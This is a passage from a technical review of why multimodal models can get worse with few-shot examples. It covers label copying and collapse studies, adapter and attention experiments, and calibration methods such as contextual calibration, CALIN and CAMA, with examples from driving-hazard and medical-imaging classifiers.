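The result also depends on how the model uses its weights. If it always chooses the task with the larger weight, it scores 0.70 without examples but averages only 0.57 with one random example, because a "brake" example makes it switch tasks while a "go" example leaves its choice unchanged. The average rises to 0.66 with two examples and 0.68 with five. Such a model could show an average dip even when the examples are drawn fairly.

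### What the theory predicts

If labels cause the dip, changing the label on a single example should change its effect. In the toy model, an example labeled "brake" lowers expected accuracy to 0.468, and one labeled "go" raises it to 0.682. When half the queries get a "brake" example and half get a "go" example, expected accuracy averages 0.575, slightly above the score without examples.

More examples should then reverse the dip if their labels are mixed. Each "brake" label subtracts about 1.0 from the log-odds of judging, and each "go" label adds about 2.6, so the weight on judging grows in the long run if fewer than about 72% of the examples are labeled "brake".

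Copying also makes the effect depend on the example's label. Under both explanations, a "go" example should reduce false alarms but increase missed dangers, because the model answers "brake" less often. In the toy model, d′ should also rise because the answers depend more on the picture, but merely repeating "go" should not raise it. Counting both false alarms and missed dangers would therefore help to distinguish the explanations.

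Balancing the labels should do much less to reduce the dip in Lin and Lee's theorem, because the misleading information is in the inputs. To remove that dip, a developer would have to change the photographs or the wording of the questions. A useful experiment would therefore vary the label and the picture of a single example separately.

### Patterns that fit

Some published results roughly fit the predicted pattern. In Drive-P2D, Tang and colleagues found that several models did worse with one example than with none, then partly recovered by five. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o often got worse before it got better. Those tests used equal numbers of each class, so an excess of one label can't explain the early fall, although misleading pictures could. The single-example tests by Ahmad and colleagues support the prediction about labels, since a "Yes" example gave higher scores than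 a "No" example, but copying would also explain that result.

But one example does not generally lower performance. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) tested base models on 21 multimodal benchmarks and found that gains were generally larger with three examples than with one. The benefit grew with model size and training data, and varied considerably by type of task. The theory allows for this, because one example can suggest the right task as easily as a wrong one. Because it allows either result, the theory is hard to test unless researchers say in advance which wrong task the examples should suggest.

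### Falls that never recover

Some models keep getting worse as they are given more examples. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) reports that Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on a four-way image task fell from 94% to 38% as the number of correctly labelled examples grew to 64.

A small enough δ can delay the recovery for any number of examples, but the fall itself is harder to explain with this theory. A score of 94% without examples suggests that the model already had nearly all its weight on the right task, and fair examples of that task should have kept it there. The theory could explain the fall only if the pictures strongly suggested some other task, and nothing in the result suggests that they did.

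Balancing the labels doesn't always prevent a drop in accuracy either. In the Princeton tests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model became less accurate on unusual object directions when given 16 balanced examples, while larger models became more accurate.

Extra images can also do harm even when the model doesn't have to guess the task. *TwinICL* (2026) told models what the task was, then added the inputs of 16 examples without their answers. The added images lowered accuracy in some models, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B showed no average loss. Adding the answers generally made the same images more useful.

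*Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (Wang and Li, 2026) proposes another explanation. Wang and Li compared the same tasks in text and in images, and found that performance was similar without examples but much worse on images once examples were present. In their analysis, models work out the task from the examples but don't reliably apply it to the query. In the toy model, the weight on "judge the scene" would be high, but that task's accuracy would have dropped below 0.70. A benchmark score doesn't show whether this happened or the model chose the wrong task.

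### Whether real models update this way

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the theory's basic assumption on text models. The models saw 50 flips of a biased coin and then generated more. A Bayesian model's average forecast for a later flip must equal its forecast for the next one, because the flips it generates itself contain no new information about the coin.

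Most models passed over 25 generated flips, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common over 100 flips, where small errors can build up more. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on a short run. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records that listed a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

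The order of examples raises a similar problem. If the examples are independent, a Bayesian model should give the same answer in any order, but many real models don't. (The version by Xie and colleagues is less strict, because the joins between examples affect its predictions. In their small models, reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points.)

A model can still be approximately Bayesian in some settings. The coin-flip results in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* were close to Bayesian, and *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that models trained for the purpose can match ideal Bayesian predictions. General-purpose multimodal models are trained very differently, and no one has shown that they keep weights over possible tasks and update them in a Bayesian way.

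## Evidence from inside the models

Researchers who have a model's weights can investigate whether it inferred the wrong task from its examples or inferred the right task but performed it badly. They can record the model's internal activations as it processes the image and produces an answer, or change one part of the model and see whether the answer changes.

### From image to answer

An image encoder turns each image into a list of numerical features. A connector, usually a small network, converts these into image tokens, which have the same form as text tokens. The language model then receives a single sequence of tokens, with the example's image, question and answer followed by the query's image and question.

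The language model is a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token with information from the tokens before it. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes its own set of weights, called attention, that determines how much each earlier token contributes. After the last layer, the model predicts the first word of its answer from the final input token.

To learn from an example, a model has to connect the example's answer to the right features of the example's image, then apply that connection to the query. The connection could fail to form in the early layers, or it could form but have no effect on the late layers, which determine the output word.

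### Collapse after a single correct example

Rostami investigated why Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 94% to 38% as the number of correctly labeled examples in its prompt grew to 64. The task, CIFAR-4, was to sort small photographs into four categories, including cats and birds. The model always answered with a valid category name, so formatting errors can't explain the drop.

The first example did nearly all of the damage, lowering accuracy to 43%. Accuracy rose to 61% with two examples and then settled in the low 40s. With one example, 83% of the model's answers matched that example's label. An unbiased model would match it about 25% of the time by chance, so the model must have copied the label in roughly 77% of cases. If it was right 94% of the time in the remaining cases, its accuracy would be 41%, very close to the actual 43%.

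Copying the last label explains much less of the accuracy lost with more examples. Only 35–42% of answers then matched that label, and the same calculation predicts an accuracy of 78–85%, but the model scored 44–61%. The model may have copied labels from earlier examples, or the extra pictures may have disrupted it in some other way.

LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B fell further, from 72% to 4% with eight examples, below the 25% expected from guessing. But in the models that fell below chance, 90–98% of the outputs were malformed, so this drop is weak evidence about the model's judgment.

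Rostami also tested four commercial models on CIFAR-4. Claude Sonnet 4.5, since superseded, fell from 88% with no examples to 12% with four, then partly recovered. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro showed no similar drop. The Claude result comes from a single run on 24 to 40 images, and Rostami does not report how many answers were malformed. These models tended to answer at length, and Rostami apparently did not use the stricter prompt for one-word answers written for a companion test. However, Claude scored 100% on a similar task with plain shapes, so it had no general problem with the answer format.

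Ten of the 11 open models did worse on CIFAR-4 with examples than without. The distinction between "collapsing" and "resistant" models is loose. LLaVA-OneVision-7B is classed as resistant even though its score fell from 100% to 71%, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which fell from 92% to 64%, is classed as collapsing. Scores fell much less on open-ended questions about images, where 16 examples lowered Qwen2-VL-2B's score from 70% to 62%.

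Rostami attributes the collapse to how developers post-train a model and not to its size. The study did not vary post-training, and one of its comparisons points the other way. By Rostami's own account, Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2-VL-7B share a training recipe and differ only in scale. With 16 examples, the smaller model lost 50 points and the larger one lost 17. (Size isn't the whole explanation either, since an 11-billion-parameter Llama model lost 60 points with eight.)

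### Surviving examples and learning from them

A model that ignores the examples it is given can keep the accuracy it had without them. To distinguish this from learning, Rostami gave the categories invented names, so cats might be called "blorp". Nothing in a model's training links cats to "blorp", so the model can learn the link only from the examples, and its accuracy without them should be near 25%.

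The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-4, in per cent, without examples and then with 16 for the two Qwen2-VL models or eight for the others:

| Model | Ordinary names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94 → 44 | 28 → 35 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 80 → 73 | 28 → 31 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96 → 79 | 32 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96 → 96 | 24 → 61 |

The examples mostly did not hurt SmolVLM-2B's performance, but it learned almost nothing from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance collapsed with ordinary names, but it learned the invented ones, as did the other three commercial models. With eight examples, the four models scored between 50% and 89% on the invented names.

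A third version of the prompt kept the ordinary names but shuffled them among the example pictures. A model that learns which label goes with which picture should do worse with shuffled labels, but Qwen2-VL-2B scored about the same as with correct ones. This result is consistent with the model not using the examples. It is also consistent with the model copying a label from them, because a copied label is right for the query about a quarter of the time whether or not it was right for its own picture.

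Learning also took more examples than collapse did. Qwen2-VL-7B made no progress on the invented names with one or two examples, then reached 57% with four and 72% with eight. A short prompt can therefore create a risk of copying before the examples help the model.

Both abilities matter in practice. A model that already recognises malignant lesions mainly needs to avoid being misled by the examples, while a model applying a new rule, such as DriveAnswer's distance thresholds, needs to learn from them.

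### Adding capacity early or late

To find where learning fails, Rostami ran what the paper calls a lesion-and-rescue experiment, although it didn't damage any part of the model. Rostami trained adapters in different parts of Qwen2-VL-2B for 150 steps each, using examples with invented names. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that can be trained while the rest of the model stays frozen. Rostami then tested the model on new images with 16 examples.

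| Position of the adapter | Plain shapes (%) | CIFAR-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 34 |
| Connector | 91 | 69 |
| Early layers | 96 | 64 |
| Middle layers | 63 | 59 |
| Late layers | 8 | 23 |
| All layers | 94 | 65 |

The early and late layers are the fair comparison because their adapters were nearly equal in size. The connector's adapter was much smaller but still raised accuracy on shapes from 39% to 91%. Because everything else stayed frozen, these gains are causal evidence that, in this model, a small change near the point where images and text are combined is enough to produce learning from examples.

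This does not show that the original fault was in the early layers. A change in an early layer affects every later layer, so it can compensate for weaknesses in them, while a late adapter can only act on the output of earlier layers. The early layers would therefore have an advantage in this test even if the fault were spread throughout the model. Rostami also tried the reverse, using adapters to induce a collapse in a robust model, and the effect was weak and diffuse.

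The late adapter scored 8% on shapes, which is suspiciously low. Rostami says this adapter reinforced the copying of recent labels, but copying would score about 25%. The model may have given names that weren't among the permitted answers, but the paper does not report how often this happened in the experiment. Its equations use the query's invented name as the training target, while its account of the method uses the true name. A model that had learned to give true names would score zero here, even if it recognised every shape.

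Another problem is that the table measures learning, while the claim is about collapse, and the study shows that the two do not always change together. The connector and early adapters restored accuracy on shapes to about 99% with ordinary names. Rostami gives no matching figure for the late adapter, so it is unclear whether only the early positions prevent collapse.

Two other small models gave broadly similar results on CIFAR-4 with invented names. In InternVL3-2B, accuracy was 73% with a middle-layer adapter and 19% with a late one, although scores varied a lot between runs. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy reached 77% with a middle-layer adapter, but a late one also helped, raising it from 38% to 59%. The evidence for an early fault is therefore strongest in Qwen2-VL-2B. No one has run the experiment on Claude, whose weights are not public.

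### A repair trained on shapes

Rostami turned the experiment into a repair called CIRCA. Its main component is a single adapter on the connector and the early and middle layers, which is trained once on plain shapes with invented names and then used for other tasks without further training. The table shows accuracy on the two unseen tasks before and after the repair, with 16 examples and invented names. Fashion-4 contains pictures of clothing.

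| Model | Shapes, after (%) | CIFAR-4, unseen (%) | Fashion-4, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 99 | 34 → 71 | 18 → 60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76 | 38 → 68 | 29 → 40 |
| InternVL3-2B | 58 | 22 → 36 | 28 → 43 |

The large gains suggest that the adapter taught the model to use examples in general, since knowing invented names for shapes doesn't help with cats or shirts. The three smallest gains, of 11 to 15 points, are each only about two standard errors. An adapter on the late layers alone also raised Qwen2-VL-2B's Fashion-4 score from 18% to 37%, so changing those layers can help somewhat. Removing the connector from the repair made almost no difference.

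All of these transfer results use invented names, so they don't show whether the repair prevents the fall from 94% to 38% that prompted the study. Even after the repair, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 71% on CIFAR-4, well below the 94% it scored with ordinary names and no examples. A developer whose categories already have familiar names would do better to leave the examples out.

CIRCA also includes a rule for limiting the number of examples when the model starts to copy. It scored 21% on CIFAR-4, but this test also used invented names, so the model could learn the answers only from the examples that the rule limits. Whether the rule protects accuracy on familiar categories has not been tested.

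### Examples without their pictures

A model that poorly connects example answers to example pictures might still respond to the answers alone. Two attention studies from 2025 tested this by removing the pictures.

In the first paper, *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (July 2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave three open models four examples, with or without the pictures. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 78.6% with no examples, 78.7% with text-only examples and 79.1% with complete ones. Neither the text nor the pictures added much. The model could already answer most of these questions from the query image, so the result is weak evidence that it relies more on the text in examples than on the pictures.

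Chen and colleagues therefore built TrueMICL, a set of seven tasks that require the example pictures. In one, each picture shows a clock and the answer is the product of the two numbers its hands point to, a rule that the model has to work out. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | No examples | Four examples, text only | Four complete examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.4 | 41.0 | 77.7 |
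| Idefics3-8B | 26.0 | 29.1 | 42.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 23.0 | 27.9 | 44.6 |

All three models gained far more from the images than from the text. The paper's claim that current models neglect example images is therefore too strong, at least for Qwen2-VL. The models may still have underused the images. In one measurement, image tokens received only 28% of the attention, and a small trained adjustment that raised this share to 46.7% also improved accuracy.

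The October study, *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025), found that models used the pictures much less. It tested seven models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of photographs, scoring their captions by similarity to human-written ones. Each example was a photograph similar to the query, with its caption. When the researchers blacked out the example photographs and kept the captions, most models scored about the same. Both LLaVA models and one version of InstructBLIP scored higher when the example photographs were missing altogether.

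The task made the photographs easy to ignore. If an example shows a dog on a beach and the query is a similar photograph, the example's caption, "a dog runs along the sand", is useful even if the model doesn't use the example's photograph. The models were also old by then, and some had been trained on only one image at a time. One of these, LLaVA v1.5, scored zero with eight or more examples.

A safety classifier that used only the text of its examples would have a serious weakness. Suppose a driving prompt contains a photograph of a child stepping off the kerb, labelled "Extreme risk". A model that uses the photograph can learn how close a pedestrian has to be for that rating, but one that uses only the text learns just that the answer to a similar question was "Extreme risk". In the log-odds rule, the example then adds a shift toward danger without changing how the model reads the query.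 Replacing the photograph with one of an empty motorway, while keeping the label, would not change the answer.

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a mechanism in text models that could produce such a shift. They studied the function vector, a direction in internal activity that causes a model to perform the task in the prompt. The vector for several examples was close to a weighted sum of the vectors for single examples. The weights changed with the context, as attention moved to the more informative examples, so five examples would not have five times the effect of one.

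How much images matter depends on the model and the task. They were essential in the Princeton leg-counting experiment but made little difference to IDEFICS with retrieved examples.

### Attention weights and causes

Removing a picture and measuring how the answer changes is a causal test, whereas attention weights are only correlational, because a model may attend to a token without using it. One InstructBLIP model in the October study concentrated its attention on the images and ignored the captions, yet it scored higher on two of the three sets when dos Santos and colleagues blacked out the example images.

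Low attention to an image is also poor evidence that the image has no influence. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) tested models with single images and blocked the answer's tokens from attending to the image. The model could still describe some of what was there, because the question's tokens had already gathered information from the image. When the question's tokens were blocked instead, the model failed completely. The content of an example image could likewise reach the answer through the text around it.

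*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) tests how well attention identifies the parts of a model that matter. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Kadir and Sonntag picked the 100 attention heads that attended most to the relevant part of an image, then blocked those heads from the image while the model answered questions about photographs. When they picked heads by the attention of the prompt's last token, blocking them was not clearly more harmful than blocking random heads. When they used the attention of the question's words, blocking the two clearest sets of heads lowered the probability of the right answer by about 12 percentage points.

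This bears on Wang and Li's explanation of why models infer a task from pictured examples but apply it unreliably to the query. In their task, the model had to name the odd one out in a picture by shape or by colour, and the examples showed which property to use. In the middle layers, the example labels attended mainly to the correct object, even when the final answer was wrong. The prompt's last token attended to those labels and objects only in later layers, when the link between labels and objects had already weakened. Wang and Li conclude that the model forms the right rule but applies it too late. Their claim about timing depends on the last token's attention, the measure that did worst in Kadir and Sonntag's test.

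Wang and Li also forced attention to spread evenly over the image tokens. With four examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 69% to 45%, the same as without examples. This shows that precise attention to images matters, but the intervention may have blurred the query image as well as the example images. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell to zero, which suggests that the change broke the model. When Wang and Li instead strengthened attention to the relevant parts of the example images, accuracy rose by at most about one point. Late consultation may therefore be only a small part of the problem, or the adjustment may not have corrected it.

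Rostami traces the failure to an early stage, where the model connects image and text, whereas Wang and Li find that the early steps work and the later ones fail. The findings may differ because the studies tested different sets of models. Wang and Li tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which learned well in Rostami's tests. Small models may fail to connect image and text, while larger ones make the connection but use it poorly.

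These experiments used shapes, clocks, captions and everyday objects rather than safety-relevant tasks, and no mistake was worse than any other. Qwen2-VL-2B seems to have copied a single example's label 77% of the time. If a model did the same when answering hazard questions, one "safe" example would make it miss at least 77% of dangers, and one "danger" example would make it raise a false alarm in at least 77% of harmless scenes.

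## Trials of ways to correct the shift

If examples have shifted a model's default answer, a developer can try to shift it back. Most corrections adjust the answer probabilities without changing the model. Researchers call this calibration, which can mean either removing a lean toward an answer or making confidence match accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A method can remove the lean without making confidence match accuracy, and vice versa.

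### Dividing out an empty query

The best-known way to remove a model's bias toward particular answers is contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021. The developer keeps the instruction and examples, replaces the query with a placeholder such as "N/A", and records the probability of each answer. For a real query, the developer divides each answer's probability by its probability for the placeholder, then rescales the results to add up to one.

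Suppose that the empty query gives "danger" 0.8 and "safe" 0.2, and a real query gives them 0.7 and 0.3:

danger: 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875

safe: 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5

After rescaling, "danger" has 37% and "safe" has 63%, so the answer changes to "safe". In the log-odds rule, the method subtracts 1.39 from every sum, so the model now answers "danger" only when the raw probability of "danger" is above 0.8.

On text tasks, this correction raised GPT-3's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The smallest GPT-3 model in the study showed the one-shot dip, doing worse with one example than with none, on four of six classification tasks. On one of them, sorting texts into 14 topics, adding an example lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9% without the correction but raised it from 38.7% to 61.6% with it. On two others, the correction reduced the drop to between two and four points, and on the fourth it widened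 the drop from 11 points to 17. The paper counts the drop as removed in three of the four cases, but its published scores show this in only one. A shifted default therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the dip in this old model.

The method is still in use. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) applies it with a separate empty query for each order of the options, since each order can bias the model differently.

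### When an empty query is the wrong standard

Contextual calibration assumes that a model given nothing to judge should give every answer equal probability, which may be wrong for safety decisions. In the example above, the model leans toward "danger" with odds of four to one, which has the same effect as treating a missed danger as four times as bad as a false alarm. Dividing out this lean makes the two errors count equally, although they shouldn't when the decision is about safety on a road.

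When danger is rare, the method can cause the opposite problem. If 5% of cases are dangerous, a well-informed model should give "danger" a probability of about 5% on an empty query. Dividing by the empty-query probabilities multiplies the odds of danger by 19, so a real query at 10% rises to 68% and becomes a false alarm.

An "empty" query may also carry meaning. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested contextual calibration on a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, the two seem to match, so the model leans toward "yes" for a reason that doesn't apply to real queries. Contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google text model, from 81% to 57% on this task.

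Their alternative estimates the lean from a batch of real queries by averaging the model's log-probability for each answer, then subtracts that average. Over 13 text tasks, PaLM 2-S scored 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with the batch method. The method also improved CLIP, an older model that matches images to captions, by 12% on average over three image tasks. About ten unlabelled queries were enough for a good estimate.

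But this method can cause false alarms when dangers are rare. Suppose that 95 of 100 scenes are harmless, each with log-odds of −2 for "danger", and five are dangerous, each with log-odds of +2. The average is −1.8, so subtracting it moves every scene 1.8 toward "danger". A slightly less clear harmless scene, at −1.5, would move to +0.3 and become a false alarm. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) treats batch calibration as a probe of where the bias lies, not as a fix ready for deployment.

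### Confidence gaps between patient groups

Shen, Szeto and colleagues adapted the empty query to multimodal models in *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness*, a paper for the 2025 MICCAI medical imaging conference. They gave GPT-4o-mini four randomly chosen patients as examples and tested it on detecting glaucoma in eye photographs (364 test patients), malignancy in skin lesions (1,062) and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays (1,062).

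They measured expected calibration error, which is the average distance between a model's confidence and its accuracy among answers with similar confidence. They then compared this error between men and women, between patients under 60 and older ones, and between the four combinations of sex and age. The table shows results before and after their correction, CALIN. Accuracy is in per cent, and the other figures are in percentage points:

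| Task | Accuracy | Calibration error | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | 78.30 → 78.57 | 19.13 → 5.97 | 4.84 → 1.53 | 19.37 → 9.52 | 15.15 → 6.14 |
| Skin lesions | 74.76 → 74.76 | 23.70 → 2.68 | 5.01 → 4.43 | 30.25 → 3.14 | 20.66 → 3.11 |
| Chest X-rays | 66.38 → 68.55 | 28.09 → 17.12 | 4.92 → 3.65 | 23.28 → 1.60 | 16.33 → 3.48 |

Before correction, the model's confidence was much less reliable for one age group than for the other. Selecting balanced examples is meant to prevent such gaps, whereas CALIN adjusts the model's probabilities afterwards.

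CALIN asks two kinds of empty question, both without an image. One is general ("Does an arbitrary fundus show glaucoma?", where the fundus is the back of the eye), and the other names a patient group. Each produces a set of multipliers, which are one divided by the answer probabilities. If the general question gives "positive" 0.8 and "negative" 0.2, the multipliers are 1.25 and 5. If the question about men gives 0.6 and 0.4, they are 1.67 and 2.5. CALIN blends each general multiplier u with the group's multiplier s:

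c = u + (s − u) × exp(−|s − u| / (√α + 1))

Here α is the largest difference between any group's multiplier and the general one. The exponential reduces the group's weight when its multiplier is far from the general one, in case mentioning men shifted the model's probabilities too much. If men have the largest difference, the blended multipliers are about 1.61 for "positive" and 4.05 for "negative". For a real image of a man's eye with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the products are 1.12 and 1.22, so the answer narrowly changes to "negative". With the group's multipliers alone, it would have stayed "positive".

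Both levels of correction seem to matter. On skin lesions, the general correction alone barely reduced the calibration error, from 23.70 to 22.55. The group correction alone reduced it to 14.13, but accuracy fell by ten points. Blending the two works well, which is a little surprising given how poorly each does alone. One may leave the model too confident and the other not confident enough, but the published comparison covers only this dataset.

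The correction changed the model's confidence more than its accuracy. Based on the accuracies, the model made one more correct diagnosis out of 364 for glaucoma and 23 more out of 1,062 for X-rays, with no net change for skin lesions. Better confidence estimates are still useful to a hospital that sends uncertain cases to a doctor.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with correcting leans. CALIN's last step turns the two products back into probabilities with a softmax function, which also reduces extreme confidence. If the model assigns exactly 50% to each answer on an empty question, there is no lean to remove, but the softmax still lowers a raw confidence of 99% to 88%.

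Shen and colleagues justify the even split by assuming that nobody can identify the right label without the image. That is true for a single patient, but glaucoma is more common in older people, so the right probability without the image isn't 50% for every age group.

### A separate correction for each query

When a system retrieves new examples for each query, the model's bias toward an answer can change with each query. A per-query version of contextual calibration sends three empty queries for each real one, so every decision takes four model calls instead of one. Tan and colleagues avoid these extra calls with Surprise Calibration, a method for text models published in June 2025.

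A language model reads its examples in order, so it predicts each label before reaching it. If the label is "danger" and the model gave it a 10% probability, the surprise is −ln 0.1, or 2.3; at 90%, it is only 0.1. Tan and colleagues found that more surprising labels went with larger shifts toward those labels. They trained a small network to take the sequence of surprises and predict how much to adjust each answer's log-probability for the query.

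Average accuracy across eight text datasets, with three retrieved examples, rose from 74.1% to 78.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 77.4% to 81.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Half of the 7B model's gain came from one dataset. Per-query contextual calibration lowered the 3B model's average by 1.3 points and raised the 7B model's by 0.8.

It is less clear that correcting each query separately caused the gain. The network learns from labelled cases, and a simpler method that used them to fit one fixed correction gained 2.7 and 2.2 points, more than half the network's gain. The per-query version of batch calibration did no better on average than the fixed version.

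Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, could not get Surprise Calibration to work across tasks with different numbers of answers. Their own method, CalibFormer, also uses the model's predictions on the examples, but uses them to estimate how likely the model's answer to the query is to be right. They trained it once, on three models and ten text tasks, and then used it on four other models and eight other tasks. It cut average calibration error by 41% to 73%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with random examples, the error fell from 12.2 to 4.5 points. CalibFormer rescales the probabilities without changing which answer ranks highest, so it makes the model's confidence more accurate but does not correct a shifted default answer.

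### Adjusting attention

*CAMA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025; a version was published at the AAAI conference in March 2026 as *Make LVLMs Focus*) changes how a multimodal model processes its examples. Li, Yang and colleagues compared prompts that led to right answers with prompts that led to wrong ones. When the answer was right, the early layers paid more attention to the parts of each image that its text described, and the middle layers drew more information from the example most relevant to the query. Examples near the start of the prompt had the least influence.

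CAMA strengthens both patterns while the model runs, without training. In two early layers, it finds the 20% of each image's tokens that gain the most attention as the model moves from the question to the answer, and raises the attention they receive. In some middle layers, it raises attention to each example in proportion to its similarity to the query. Both stages give earlier examples an extra boost.

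The tests used seven benchmarks of questions about images, with eight random examples per prompt. The scores are average accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Without CAMA | With CAMA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 47.95 | 50.30 |
| Idefics2-8B | 49.16 | 51.89 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 65.33 | 68.94 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.85 | 73.00 |

Accuracy rose in all 28 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 3 points. For comparison, Li and colleagues also tried correcting the output by running the model again with blank example images and adjusting its answer by the difference between the two runs. This changed average accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.2 points.

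A uniform shift can't change AUROC, but CAMA raised the models' average AUROC on hateful memes from 75.2 to 77.5. The best competing method reached 76.5, about a point lower.

These gains don't show that the models learned more from the examples. CAMA also raises attention to the relevant parts of the query image, which could help by itself. The main comparisons all use eight examples, so they don't show whether a model with CAMA and examples beats the same model with no examples.

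### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Answer probabilities and an empty query | A fixed lean from the wording or examples |
| Batch calibration | Answer probabilities and a batch of unlabelled queries | The same |
| CALIN | Answer probabilities, each patient's group and an empty query per group | Unreliable confidence that differs between groups |
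| Surprise Calibration | Answer probabilities for the query and each example, plus labelled training cases | A lean that changes with the examples |
| CalibFormer | Answer probabilities for the query and each example, plus a calibrator trained on other tasks | Unreliable confidence |
| CAMA | Access to the model's internals | Too little attention to relevant images and examples |

Many commercial services don't provide answer probabilities, and few companies give customers access to a model's internals. The CIRCA repair also needs the weights and some training. Ahmad and colleagues recorded only the verdicts of their over-accepting judge, so nobody could apply these corrections to their results afterwards. Models that reason before they answer are also harder to correct, because their written reasoning may have pushed an option's probability close to 100% by the time they choose it.

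### Setting a threshold from the costs

Once probabilities are reliable, a developer can choose a lean deliberately. Let p be the probability of danger, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. Answering "safe" has an expected cost of p × M, and answering "danger" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A. "Danger" is the cheaper answer when

p > A / (A + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the model should answer "danger" whenever the probability of danger is above 1/10. The query that contextual calibration changed to "safe" had a corrected probability of danger of 37%, so the right answer is still "danger". The expected loss from answering "safe" is 0.37 × 9, or 3.3, compared with 0.63 from answering "danger".

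That 37% assumes that half of all cases are dangerous. If the true rate is 5%, the log-odds fall by another 2.94, from −0.54 to −3.48, or a probability of 3%. "Safe" is the right answer unless a miss is more than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. The developer therefore has to remove the accidental bias, adjust for the real base rate, and only then weigh misses against false alarms.

A low threshold requires accurate probabilities at the low end. After CALIN, the average calibration error on X-rays was still 17 points, far too large for a threshold of 10%. Correcting only the shift may not be enough, because Wang and colleagues found that irrelevant text also shrank LLaVA's margins to about 55% of their size. Removing the shift restores most answers at a 50% threshold, since shrinking a margin doesn't change its sign. But a harmless scene with a margin of −3.5, or a probability of 3%,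 would still end up at −1.9, or 13%, and set off an alarm at a 10% threshold.

Changing the decision threshold can be enough when a model's only fault is a bias toward one class. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) studied models that learn from examples in tables of data. Their probabilities were accurate when the examples were balanced but skewed toward the more common class when they were not, and the paper recommends a simple change of threshold. Multimodal models can fail in more ways than these tabular models, so the same correction may not be enough for them.

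### Evidence the model did not use

Correcting a model's default answer cannot supply visual evidence that the model failed to use. Suppose a model misses a child's shoes under a van and gives the same probability of danger with and without them. A method that adjusts only this probability will label both scenes "danger" or both "safe". CALIN can adjust predictions differently for patients of different ages, and Surprise Calibration can do so for queries with different examples, but neither method processes the image again.

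Adjusting the threshold would do little for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, because its d′ on MSSBench's chat questions is only 0.12. To refuse 90% of the unsafe requests, it would also have to refuse about 88% of the safe ones.

The same limit applies to examples that fail to teach a rule. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, five examples only biased Gemma-4-E4B toward the bottom object. Removing that bias would return the model to choosing each half about equally often, but would not teach it which half the developer wanted.

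Making a model use more of the image requires changing how it processes the image, as CAMA does, or how it learns. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) changes two stages of training to discourage models from relying on language patterns and neglecting the image. Developers who only have access to a finished commercial model can't make these training changes, but they can change the prompt, switch models or pass doubtful cases to a person. Passing cases on works only if the model is uncertain about the ones it gets wrong.
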